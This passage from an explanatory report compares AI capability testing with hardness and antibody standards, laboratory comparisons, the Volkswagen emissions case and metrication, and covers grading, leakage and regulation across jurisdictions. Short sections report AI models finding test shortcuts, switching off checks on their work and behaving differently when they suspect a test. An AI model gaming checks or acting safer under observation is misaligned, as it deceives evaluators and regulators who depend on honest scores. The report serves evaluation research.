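| Pass rate | The chosen tasks | The model completes twice as many of those tasks |
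| Time horizon | How long METR's experts take | The tasks it completes half the time take people twice as long |
| Capability index | Two models with agreed scores | Nothing, because the zero is arbitrary |
| Human-based level | The estimated share of people who could succeed | From level 1 to 2 with a base of 10, one person in a hundred could succeed instead of one in ten |

Engineers and doctors have long worked with measures that share some of these limits. Rockwell hardness has no unit, yet steelmakers write it into contracts. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, increases the force, and reduces it again. The operator uses the increase in the depth of the dent, *d*, in millimetres:

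hardness = 100 − *d* / 0.002

This hardness scale starts at 100 and drops by one for every 0.002 millimetres that the dent deepens, so a dent that deepens by 0.08 millimetres gives a hardness of 60. The 100 and the 0.002 are conventions, much like the numbers Epoch chose for its index. Standards specify the shape of the diamond that makes the dent, the forces and how long the machine applies them, so laboratories can check every part of the procedure against ordinary physical units.

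They also test the whole machine on reference blocks, pieces of metal whose hardness a more accurate laboratory has measured. If a block certified at 60 gives 62, the operator knows the machine is wrong. National laboratories compare their own machines by measuring the same blocks. Softer metals need a different test, Rockwell B, which uses a ball and less force. No exact formula converts between the two scales for all metals, so engineers use approximate tables for particular materials.

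Medicine has a harder version of the same problem, because two batches of a biological product, such as an antibody or a hormone, can contain the same mass of material but have different effects. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore defines an international unit for many such products by setting aside a batch and declaring how many units each container holds. Laboratories test their own samples alongside that batch.

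In December 2020, for example, WHO adopted a standard for antibodies against the virus that causes Covid-19. It consisted of plasma from people who had recovered, with an assigned strength of 1,000 units per millilitre. Suppose one laboratory's test gives a reading of 200 for the standard and 400 for a patient, while another laboratory's more sensitive test gives 600 and 1,200. The raw readings differ by a factor of three, but both laboratories find the patient's sample twice as strong as the standard, so both report 2,000 units per millilitre.

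The batch eventually runs out. WHO then has laboratories in several countries test the old and new batches side by side, and gives the new one a value that keeps the unit as close as possible to its previous size. The unit stays in use after the material that defined it is gone, although each replacement can introduce a small error.

### What AI testers could copy

A fixed procedure would be the easiest part to copy. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what an evaluator should specify, including the exact version of the model, its settings and tools, the computing budget, the instructions and the scoring rule. An evaluation standard could fix each of these, as the Rockwell standards fix the diamond and the forces.

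Fixing every test condition could lead testers to underestimate some AI models, a problem steelmakers don't face. METR chooses the software that connects each model to its tools, and adjusts it on practice tasks, because a poor set-up can hide what the model can do. Requiring the same set-up for every model would make results easier to repeat, but underestimating a model could be dangerous in a test for hacking ability. A standard could instead fix how testers search for a good set-up, including how long they may take, or require one score with a common set-up and another with the best one they can find.

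AI evaluators could also use reference samples, which have one advantage over physical ones. A hardness block eventually has no room for more dents and WHO's containers run out, but anyone can make a perfect copy of a model whose developer has published its parameters. A regulator could keep a few such models and require every evaluator to test one alongside each new model. Suppose one evaluator gets 50% for the reference model and 70% for the new one, while another, using less computation, gets 40% and 60%. Their scores for each model differ by 10 points, but both find that the new model scores 20 points higher than the reference model.

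This correction works only if the budget affects both models about equally. If the smaller budget had cut the new model's score to 50% and the reference model's to 45%, the second evaluator would have found an improvement of only 5 points. Medical laboratories have a similar problem, so they dilute the standard and the sample several times and check that the readings fall in the same way. AI evaluators could run both models at several budgets and do the same check.

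Reference models would need to be replaced as AI improves, because an old model that fails every task can't be used to detect a problem with the set-up. METR (2026) did something like WHO's replacement of an old batch when it introduced a larger set of tasks in January. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most fell within their earlier margins of error. Replacing a test before it stops being useful is a larger problem, but testing the same models on the old and new versions at least shows how much of a change in scores comes from the test.

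Laboratories can also compare results, but only if developers give several evaluators the same access to a model. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, describes precise and repeatable measurement of AI risks as an important open area. Better measurement would let developers and regulators work with smaller safety margins.

Testers could therefore make AI scores repeatable without a physical reference, though they would have to maintain the procedure and the reference models permanently, as laboratories do for hardness and antibodies. The reasons people trust those measures are harder to copy. Publishing a hardness test doesn't change the steel, but developers can train their next model to do well on a published AI test. Engineers also have a century of evidence on how hardness relates to wear and strength, which is why a hardness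 of 60 is useful to someone buying a drill bit.

AI testers have much less evidence of this kind, and some of it is discouraging, such as the 17-point gap between two models that have nearly equal scores on Epoch's index. A law could set a threshold on a named version of a test and specify the set-up and reference models, but the regulator would still need separate evidence that models above the threshold are more dangerous than models below it.

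## Do testers agree, and does a score survive becoming a target?

A legal threshold on an AI test score works only if different testers get about the same result for the same model and the score keeps its meaning once developers know it matters. Measurements of length and mass meet the first condition well enough for trade. The second is rarely an issue for them, because measuring a plank doesn't change its length.

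### How national laboratories check one another

National measurement institutes regularly measure the same object and compare results. One laboratory sends out a steel block, say, and the others measure it in turn without seeing each other's figures. The first laboratory then measures it again, in case it changed on the way. Each reports a value and an uncertainty, usually the margin that should contain the true value about 95% of the time. If two laboratories report values *a* and *b* with uncertainties *u* and *v*, a common test of agreement is:

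*E* = |*a* − *b*| / √(*u*² + *v*²)

When *E* is 1 or less, the stated uncertainties can explain the difference. Suppose one laboratory finds a block 50 nanometres longer than its nominal length, with an uncertainty of 30, and another finds it 20 nanometres longer, with an uncertainty of 40. The difference is 30 and the combined uncertainty is 50, so *E* is 0.6 and the laboratories agree. If the second laboratory had found the block 20 nanometres too short, *E* would be 1.4, and at least one laboratory probably made a mistake or understated its uncertainty. BIPM publishes the results of such comparisons under a 1999 arrangement that helps countries accept one another's calibration certificates.

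### Three institutes test one model

Governments have tried something similar with AI. In November 2024, their institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first joint exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B public tests, including GSM8K and SQuAD 2.0. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD 2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes unanswerable questions to check whether the model makes up an answer.

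| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 96.2 (89.9 at first) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD 2.0, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |
| Instructions for SQuAD 2.0 | Basic, with four worked examples | Basic, with no examples | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first GSM8K result was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had given the model the same eight worked examples. They compared code and logs and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and differences in how their software extracted its final answers. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after they fixed these differences.

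The ± figures on these scores are about the size of one standard error for tests of this length, so the 95% uncertainties are roughly twice as large. With those uncertainties, the laboratories' test of agreement gives an *E* of about 1.05 on GSM8K and 9.6 on SQuAD 2.0 for the British and American results. Because both institutes used the same questions, these values probably understate the true disagreement.

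The SQuAD 2.0 gap arose because the teams deliberately wrote different instructions to see how much they mattered. In effect, the British team measured how well the model reads with simple instructions, and the US team used carefully improved ones. A regulator could use either number, but if a law specified only "the SQuAD 2.0 score", developers could exploit the gap of more than 9 points.

### When graders disagree

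Testers also have to decide whether each answer is right. Mathematics answers are easy to check, but many safety tests require judgment, which testers often leave to another AI model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a second exercise, which tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with 6,000 newly translated prompts. People who spoke those languages checked the automatic grades, which had looked fairly consistent across languages, and found discrepancies in several, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi.

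*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a third exercise, which measured how large these discrepancies were. It tested two AI agents (models that can use tools and carry out tasks) in nine languages. Each agent faced 156 tasks per language involving fraud or sensitive information. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people failed it but some AI graders passed it.

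The effect of grading errors on a score depends on their direction as well as their number. Suppose human graders pass an agent on 40% of tasks, and an AI grader disagrees with them on 25% of tasks. If every disagreement is a wrongly awarded pass, the score rises to 65%. If the errors are split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the score stays at 40%, even though a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. Two testers can therefore report the same score while disagreeing about many of the tasks.

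The human graders didn't always agree either. They debated whether an agent should send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and some gave a failing grade to behaviour that others thought harmless. The institutes first had to agree on what counted as safe, whereas two laboratories that disagree about a block's length can go back to the definition of the metre.

### What changes a hacking score

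The third exercise also produced controlled evidence on test conditions. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two openly available models, which Seah and colleagues call Model E and Model F, on two sets of hacking tasks, Intercode (79 tasks) and Cybench (40 harder tasks). Each model attempted every task ten times, and the testers changed one condition at a time.

| What changed | Model E | Model F |
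|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, from Intercode to Cybench | 67.5% to 10.5% | 56.5% to 8.2% |
| Extra instructions to reason (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.0% | 56.5% to 55.6% |
| Step-by-step instructions with an example (Intercode) | 67.5% to 62.8% | 56.5% to 50.8% |
| Randomness setting, from 0.55 to 1.15 (Intercode) | Score fell by about 39% | Little change |
| Token limit, from 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost no change | Almost no change |

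The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than any other condition, although both benchmarks test hacking. Among the other conditions, only the randomness setting had a clear effect, and only on Model E. The effect of the instructions was statistically indistinguishable from chance, even where scores fell by 5 or 6 points.

The token limit caps how much text a model can process and produce during an attempt. Doubling it made little difference because 2.5 million tokens was already more than these models could use well. But the testers estimated that at 150,000 tokens, the success rate on Cybench would barely have reached 5%. More capable models may make good use of budgets that didn't help these two, so a limit written into law could become too low.

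Conditions can also interact. When the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents usually found another way to run them, and scores fell only slightly. But on Intercode the agents used at least 13 times as many tokens. A tester who removed the tool and set a tight token limit could have seen a much larger drop.

The scoring rule could change a result more than most of these settings could. Model F succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others at 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks. It passes all 45 if one success is enough and none if every attempt must succeed, a difference of 57 percentage points in its score. Either rule could be sensible, because an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, while a company needs an agent that handles its accounts to succeed every time.

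Some failures had nothing to do with the models' ability. A search of the logs found signs of technical faults in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One task gave the wrong name for a file the agent needed, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. If every institute had used the same faulty tasks, they might have agreed closely on a score that was too low.

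These results come from two models and should not be taken as typical of today's best ones. The institutes also divided the work, so the exercise is better evidence of what changes a score than of whether separate testers would get the same one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint assessment of a Chinese model by the British and American institutes, gives 95% confidence intervals on a test of writing software attacks. Before a law relies on such a test, institutes should also run it separately and compare results only afterwards, as measurement laboratories do.

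### What official guidance asks testers to report

In January 2026, NIST announced AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide to choosing a benchmark, running it, and reporting the results, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST asks testers in the draft to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to limit their claims to what the test supports. NIST followed the draft in February with a report on calculating uncertainty, because some common methods give invalid estimates. The report uses results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

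The international network built on the NIST draft in its own first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It asks evaluators to record or report:

- the exact version of the model, which company's computers ran it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the instructions, the randomness setting, the amount of reasoning allowed and the number of attempts
- how they scored each answer and combined repeated attempts
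- the uncertainty of the result
- any statement by the model that it might be in a test.

Evaluators should also keep full logs, and check AI graders against human verdicts on a sample of answers.

NAAIMES warns against using the same questions to improve the instructions and to produce the final score. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to improve the instructions and the remaining 20% to 30% for the score. Splitting the questions this way keeps the score from being inflated but makes it less precise. If a tester keeps 25 questions of a 100-question test for scoring, the margin of error on a score of 62% doubles from about 9.5 points to 19.

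If the institutes had followed this guidance in 2024, Britain might still have reported 73.3 on SQuAD 2.0 and the United States 82.7, but readers would have known why the scores differed. The network wants everyone to score answers the same way, but lets testers vary the instructions when they want to find the best a model can do.

The guidance also leaves out much of what regulators care about. It doesn't cover tests of safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, most of the special problems of testing agents, or studies of how much AI helps people do something dangerous. NIST began work on these studies in November with a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026; SI stands for "super intelligence"). Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), helps each organisation design an assessment for its own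 needs. That suits a hospital choosing software, but two hospitals that follow it could get results they can't compare.

### When a model has seen the questions

Developers can train a model towards a test by accident as well as on purpose, because they collect training data from the internet, where many test questions and answers are public. The model may then reproduce answers from its training data to questions it couldn't otherwise solve.

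In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, commissioned more than 1,200 new problems that matched those in GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to generate the text of the original problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised them.

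The best models showed little sign of this, so leakage doesn't make every public score worthless. But an 8-point error is larger than the gap the three institutes found and corrected on the same test. They would also have missed it, because all three used the original questions. According to Keller and colleagues at NIST, how to measure this overlap between training data and tests is an open question.

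A model can also find a shortcut during the test. NAAIMES mentions models that look up answers online, switch off the checks on their work, or find solution files left in the test environment. Testers can prevent some of this by cutting off internet access and reading the logs.

A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to deal with. Seah and colleagues found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to notice that its surroundings were simulated. One agent invented an identity for an official application and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported signs that new models suspected they were being tested. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Testers can't rule this out by checking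 whether the model mentions a test, because it may suspect one without saying so.

Leakage and recognition can therefore distort scores in different directions. Leaked questions make a model look more capable than it is, while a model that recognises a test for dangerous abilities could score below its true ability. A regulator that guards only against inflated scores could miss scores that are too low.

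### What regulators did after Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product designed to detect when it was being tested. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests from signals such as speed, air pressure and steering, since usually nobody turns the steering wheel during such a test. It ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

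Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The EPA made the case public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Regulators kept the laboratory test but stopped relying on it alone. The EPA told carmakers that it would add tests and not disclose them in advance. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a road test as well. Traffic, weather and portable equipment make road results less repeatable, so the law at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties,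 which gave other companies a strong reason not to copy it.

### Which remedies work for AI

Keeping questions secret is the simplest protection against leakage. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July 2026 NIST launched a testing programme that uses data developers have not seen. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, according to *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (PYMNTS). *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) also recommends keeping test materials secure and maintaining them over time, so that developers have less chance to game the tests.

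But secrecy makes mistakes, such as the wrong file name in Intercode, harder to catch. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a compromise from Canada's institute, under which evaluators would publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about biological weapons. A regulator could also let a second institute inspect the questions in private.

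Test questions are also hard to keep secret. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could save them. Car regulators don't have this problem, since they can buy a car and test it in their own laboratory. An AI regulator could forbid developers to keep the questions, insist on running the model in a secure facility, or write new questions for each round. New questions would need to be as hard as the old ones, which testers could check by giving both sets to the same reference models.

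Surprise tests are easier to arrange. A regulator could open an ordinary customer account and test a model without telling the developer. This would also help show whether customers get the same model the evaluator approved. But an ordinary account includes the developer's safeguards, so the test would show how the product behaves, not everything the underlying model could do without them.

Unannounced tests also work less well on language models than on cars. Volkswagen's software looked for laboratory test conditions, which were absent from an ordinary drive, but a language model can also find clues in the task itself. A request to steal money from an obviously invented bank looks like a test no matter who sends it. Testers therefore need tasks that are realistic as well as unannounced. The Korean and Singaporean institutes took a step in this direction in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents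 for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), which checked whether agents could do common multi-step jobs without revealing sensitive data.

For AI, the equivalent of a road test is monitoring after release. In a March 2026 report, NIST researchers described a growing need for it as companies and governments adopt AI. Suppose an agent leaks private data in 1% of test tasks, but auditors who examine 10,000 real tasks find leaks in 300, or 3%. That difference is far too large to be chance, so either the test was unrealistic or the agent behaved better during it.

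Monitoring after release works for harm that happens often enough to be counted. Portable equipment could measure nitrogen oxides from every car on every trip, but a model's ability to help design a weapon may leave no trace until someone uses it. Monitoring would then come too late, so a regulator would still depend on tests before release. Auditors would also need access to customers' private conversations or a trustworthy summary of them.

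The two conditions also conflict. Testers agree most closely when every detail of a test is fixed, but a fixed test is the easiest to train for and to recognise. Car regulators deal with this by pairing a repeatable laboratory test with a less predictable road test, and the European Union gave the road test a wider limit. An AI regulator could similarly use a published test to compare models and a changing, secret one to enforce a threshold. The secret test would need its own allowance for error. If capable testers typically differed by 5 points and the law required extra safeguards at 70, a model that scored 68 might belong above the threshold. A cautious regulator would therefore require the safeguards from 65.

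## Does adoption spread across developers and countries?

A country may gain little from setting a good test if its people use models from developers who don't use it. The metric system spread to almost every country, helped by a treaty, trade, colonial rule and the example of neighbours, but not all of these would work the same way for AI.

### What the Metre Convention shared

On 20 May 1875, 17 states signed the Metre Convention in Paris. They agreed to jointly fund a permanent scientific bureau, now called the BIPM, to keep the international prototypes of the metre and kilogram and regularly compare each country's standards with them.

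The treaty, reproduced in the US government's *Convention—Weights and Measures*, kept any one country from controlling the prototypes. Opening the vault required three keys, held by the director of the French archives, the chairman of an international committee and the director of the bureau. The committee's 14 members all had to come from different states.

The treaty did not oblige members to use the metric system at home. The bureau would even compare the prototypes with non-metric standards that scientists used. To set each state's dues, the bureau multiplied its population in millions by three if metric use was compulsory, by two if it was optional, and by one otherwise. France, with about 36 million people and a compulsory law, counted for 108 units, while the United States, with about 39 million and an optional law, counted for 78. Charging the heaviest users most was reasonable, but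 it gave no country a reason to make metric units compulsory.

Most of the countries that signed the treaty had already chosen the metric system. The sociologist Hector Vera has dated each country's first law making metric use compulsory, and according to his dates, 12 of the 17 signatories had passed one by the end of 1875. Sweden and Norway signed as one state, but Sweden passed its law in 1874 and Norway in 1882. Argentina passed one in 1877, Denmark in 1907 and Russia in 1918, while the United States never did. The treaty gave all its members, from the start, a way to make sure that their metres matched.

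Governments could copy this division of labour for AI. A joint bureau could keep secret test questions and reference models, with several countries holding the keys. Each member could then decide whether to make the tests compulsory. But China does not belong to the international network that ran the joint testing exercises.

### How much did trade matter?

About a third of the metric countries in Vera's table did not choose the system themselves. A colonial power imposed it, or they inherited it from a larger state they later left, as Ukraine did from the Soviet Union.

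Many of the countries that did choose to go metric moved in groups. Vera's table lists 34 countries that ordered the change between 1967 and 1973, soon after Britain announced its own. Nearly all of them had been under British rule or protection. Once Britain had decided to convert, its trading partners had less reason to keep imperial units. But these countries also shared laws, textbooks and engineering standards with Britain, so the timing alone doesn't show how much trade mattered. Vera's dates also record legal commitment rather than actual use, so they count Britain as metric from 1965.

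A large trading partner can slow the change too. In the early 1970s the members of the Caribbean Free Trade Association agreed to go metric together to help build a regional market. Jamaica announced its conversion in 1973, yet in 2018 its government accepted that many people still had not switched. One suggested reason was that Jamaica's largest trading partner, the United States, uses pounds and gallons.

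Before Congress decided what to do about metrication, American officials tried to estimate how much it would benefit trade. For the National Bureau of Standards' *International Trade* (1971), they surveyed firms that traded in products whose dimensions are critical, such as pumps, tractors and computers. Exporters expected their 1975 sales to be 2.7%, or about $600 million, higher if the country had gone metric in 1970, while importers expected no change.

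The expected gain varied widely between industries. Exporters of pumps and compressors expected an 18% gain and makers of hand tools 13%, while exporters in two product groups expected a slight loss. About 13% of the exporters said they had lost orders in the previous three years because they could not supply metric goods. But when exporters ranked what helped them sell abroad, the measurement system received only 1.6% of the rankings, far behind reliability, technology and quality. American exports of these products to metric countries were already more than double those to non-metric ones, and growing slightly faster.

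These were firms' forecasts, and the country never tested them. Economists have produced more than 3,000 estimates of how the euro affected trade, but have studied metric units much less. Research on money gives a rough comparison. *Exchange-Rate Regimes and International Trade* (López-Córdova and Meissner, 2000) studied more than 1,100 pairs of countries between 1870 and 1910 and found that two countries on the gold standard traded 60% more with each other than with countries on a different monetary standard.

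A shared metre probably had a much smaller effect. An exporter paid in a foreign currency could lose money if the exchange rate moved before the payment arrived, but the conversion between inches and millimetres barely changed. NIST's *Metrication Costs and Benefits* still recommends metric units for international business, and firms that make parts to fit foreign machines have good reason to use them. Units seem to have mattered little to most other exporters.

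Trade also created supporters of a common system, though not always a majority. *Breaking Global Standards* (Vera, 2018) describes how American exporters and scientists pushed for compulsory metric use in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and how mechanical engineers helped defeat the effort.

### Five companies instead of five million shops

Getting about five frontier developers to agree on a common AI test should be easier than converting millions of shops and households, but each developer's decision matters more. Shoppers barely notice if one grocer in 100,000 keeps selling by the pound, whereas a fifth of the frontier market goes without a common test if one of five equally large developers refuses it. Getting all five to agree is also harder than the small number suggests. If each is 90% likely to agree, and they decide independently, the chance that all five do is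 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

A developer's refusal to use a common test is more serious for some purposes than for others. If four out of five developers used the test, a hospital choosing a model would still benefit from comparing their results, but a government trying to prevent a dangerous release would know too little about the fifth developer's models.

The developers also answer to different governments. All six companies in the White House accord are American, so it does not bind Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, people in other countries can download and run the model, regardless of the tests their governments require of companies that sell there.

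### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell it in the European Union, California and Australia. The training compute is 20 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

It also falls under California's SB 53, a 2025 law separate from the voluntary audit scheme in SB 813. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its most extensive duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not California's law.

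The table assumes that the developer follows the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that gives companies one way to show they comply with the AI Act.

| | European Union | California | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate the model for systemic risks, including by trying to make it misbehave | Publish a method for assessing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Independent evaluation planned |
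| Report at release | A detailed report to the AI Office | A public report that summarises the risk assessments and says how far outside evaluators took part | Not yet specified |
| If someone steals the model's parameters but nobody is hurt | Report within five days | No report required under SB 53 | Breach reporting planned, with no deadline announced |

Much of the testing could serve more than one government. The EU's code and California's law both cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over a model. A developer could test for these once and use the same results, set-up details and margins of error in both reports. The EU's code also covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to change people's beliefs on a large scale by deceiving them, which would need a separate test.

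The two reports could not be identical, because California's is public and the EU's may contain details that would help an attacker. The developer could write a full version for the AI Office and publish a shorter one for California. Incident reports would be harder to combine. In the theft example, the developer would have to tell the EU within five days but would not have to tell California. If the theft led to someone's injury, California would require a report within 15 days.

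Australia could make its rules cheaper to follow by accepting an evaluation that a developer had already commissioned for the EU. It would first need to know that the evaluator was competent and independent. The European Commission's proposed scoring system for evaluators might help, but it is not final, and Australia has not published its criteria. Until both are settled, a developer that hires one evaluator for both markets risks having to pay for a second.

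### International standards and the European delay

An international standard could reduce this duplication, but most existing ones cover other things. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) separates laws, standards, assessment procedures, tools and certification. The international standards it lists include ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work, and ISO/IEC 23894, which covers how it manages risk.

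Two developers could both follow ISO/IEC 42001 and still give their models different tests. Some standards do specify procedures, such as ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers how to measure how accurately a system sorts things into categories. That might suit software that sorts X-rays, but it would not measure whether a frontier model can help someone attack a power grid. Agarwal and Nene identify the lack of assessment procedures as one of the main gaps in AI governance.

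Europe has its own standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, with a joint AI committee called JTC 21. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers its work and that of ISO and the IEC, to help more groups take part. European standards can have more legal force than international ones. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that regulators presume an AI system complies with the law if its developer followed a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

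The Commission requested the first standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that the Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month in which the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to begin. Even then, delivery was projected for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of one standard, EN 18286, to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, 41 months after the original request.

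In a newsletter on AI standards, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay to complex work, limited resources and the need for agreement within an unusually large and diverse committee. Existing international work also did not cover some of the Act's requirements, so the committee could not simply adopt an ISO text.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says the committee would deal with comments from that consultation in the next version. This gets a standard into use sooner, but a company that points out a mistake may have to work with it until the revision. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

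These standards support the EU's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They were never meant to provide the test for frontier models, so finishing them on time would not have given the developer in the example a common procedure to use in California or Australia.

### China's own tests

China takes part in the international AI standards work but also writes its own standards, some of which are much more specific about testing. In 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published basic security requirements for generative AI services, which became a recommended national standard in 2025. The 2024 document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and to test its model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions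 it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

China already has an official procedure and a pass mark, which the EU does not have for frontier models. But one of China's main categories of unacceptable content is anything that violates "core socialist values", so it could count an accurate answer about Chinese politics as a failure when the EU would accept it. Even with the same sampling rules, the two governments could disagree about which model passed, because they want the test to detect different things.

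Other subjects offer more room for agreement. Both governments have reason to prevent a model from helping someone make a biological weapon, and they could test for that risk without agreeing on political speech. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. Such labels are easier to check than a developer's account of its own tests.

### When a weaker test pays

A country that shortened its metre to 99 centimetres would have gained very little, because foreign buyers would have measured its cloth and paid 1% less. A country with a weaker AI test might gain more, because its developers could release models sooner and spend less on safeguards, while people elsewhere bore part of the risk.

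Suppose two countries each choose between a strict and a weak test. The table gives each country's net gain in billions of dollars.

| | B has a strict test | B has a weak test |
|---|---|---|
| **A has a strict test** | A 3, B 3 | A 1, B 4 |
| **A has a weak test** | A 4, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Country A gains an extra $1 billion by choosing the weak test, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore choose the weak test and end up with $2 billion each, although strict tests would have given them $3 billion each. Either country would gain by breaking an agreement to use strict tests, whereas in the earlier example of two developers, neither gained by abandoning the common test once both had adopted it.

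Access to markets could change this. Suppose B kept out models that had not passed a strict test, and this reduced what A would get from a weak test from $4 billion to $2 billion. A would then do better to keep the strict test. But if both countries began with weak tests, neither would gain by moving first, so they would still have to change together. B would also need a reliable way to tell which models had passed.

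Countries and firms sometimes used units for advantage. Conversable Economist's *Why Didn't the US Adopt the Metric System Long Ago* (2022), drawing on work by the historian Stephen Mihm, notes that some American manufacturers saw the inch as protection from foreign rivals. Other American firms sold inch-based goods in metric countries. Still, a foreign factory could retool to make parts in inches, and a different unit did not expose people in other countries to a more dangerous product.

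### Does the largest market set the rule?

A government with a large enough market may be able to spread strict rules abroad without a treaty. Companies that want to sell there have to follow its rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's version of this the "Brussels effect". For example, Apple replaced the iPhone's charging port worldwide in 2023, before an EU law on common chargers took effect.

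Governments copy rules from their export markets too. In *Economic Integration and Diffusion of Regulatory Standards*, Rocha and Thakur followed 19 types of product regulation across 92 countries from 1995 to 2019. For each product, they measured what share of a country's exports went to places with a given rule, and whether the country then adopted that rule. To separate the effect of trade from other ties between countries, they used changes in trade that came from geography and improvements in transport.

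A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised the chance of adoption by about 6% to 12% of its average level under one method, and by 26% to 34% under a second. If the average chance in a given year were 2%, it would rise to between 2.1% and 2.2% under the first method, and to between 2.5% and 2.7% under the second. The push towards stricter rules was modest, but it is evidence against the idea that trade always pushes countries towards weaker ones.

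Rocha and Thakur also found that rules spread more readily when other people could easily check compliance. Rules about the product, such as labels, spread more than rules about how a company made it. A duty to evaluate an AI model resembles a rule about how a product is made, since a customer can't tell from using a model whether its developer ran the required tests. AI testing rules may therefore spread more slowly than the charging-port rule did.

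Software companies can also easily treat countries differently. In 2024 Meta withheld licences for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models from people and companies based in the EU, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable. In 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice. The dispute over Llama was mainly about privacy law rather than safety testing, but it shows that a developer can respond to strict regulation by offering less in that market.

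Testing is harder to confine to one market than safeguards are. Once a developer has tested a model for Europe, it saves nothing by ignoring the results when it sells the same model in Australia, but it could still turn on an extra safeguard only for European users. The detailed report goes to the AI Office, so regulators elsewhere might not learn the results unless the developer published them or the EU had an agreement to share them.

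## Can a staged timetable keep up with AI?

Metric conversion programmes could take ten years because the kilogram stayed the same while people got used to it. Australia's industries converted one after another, and a shop that bought metric scales early could still use them after the last industry had converted. A staged timetable for AI has to work while the models and the tests are both changing.

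### How long tests stay useful

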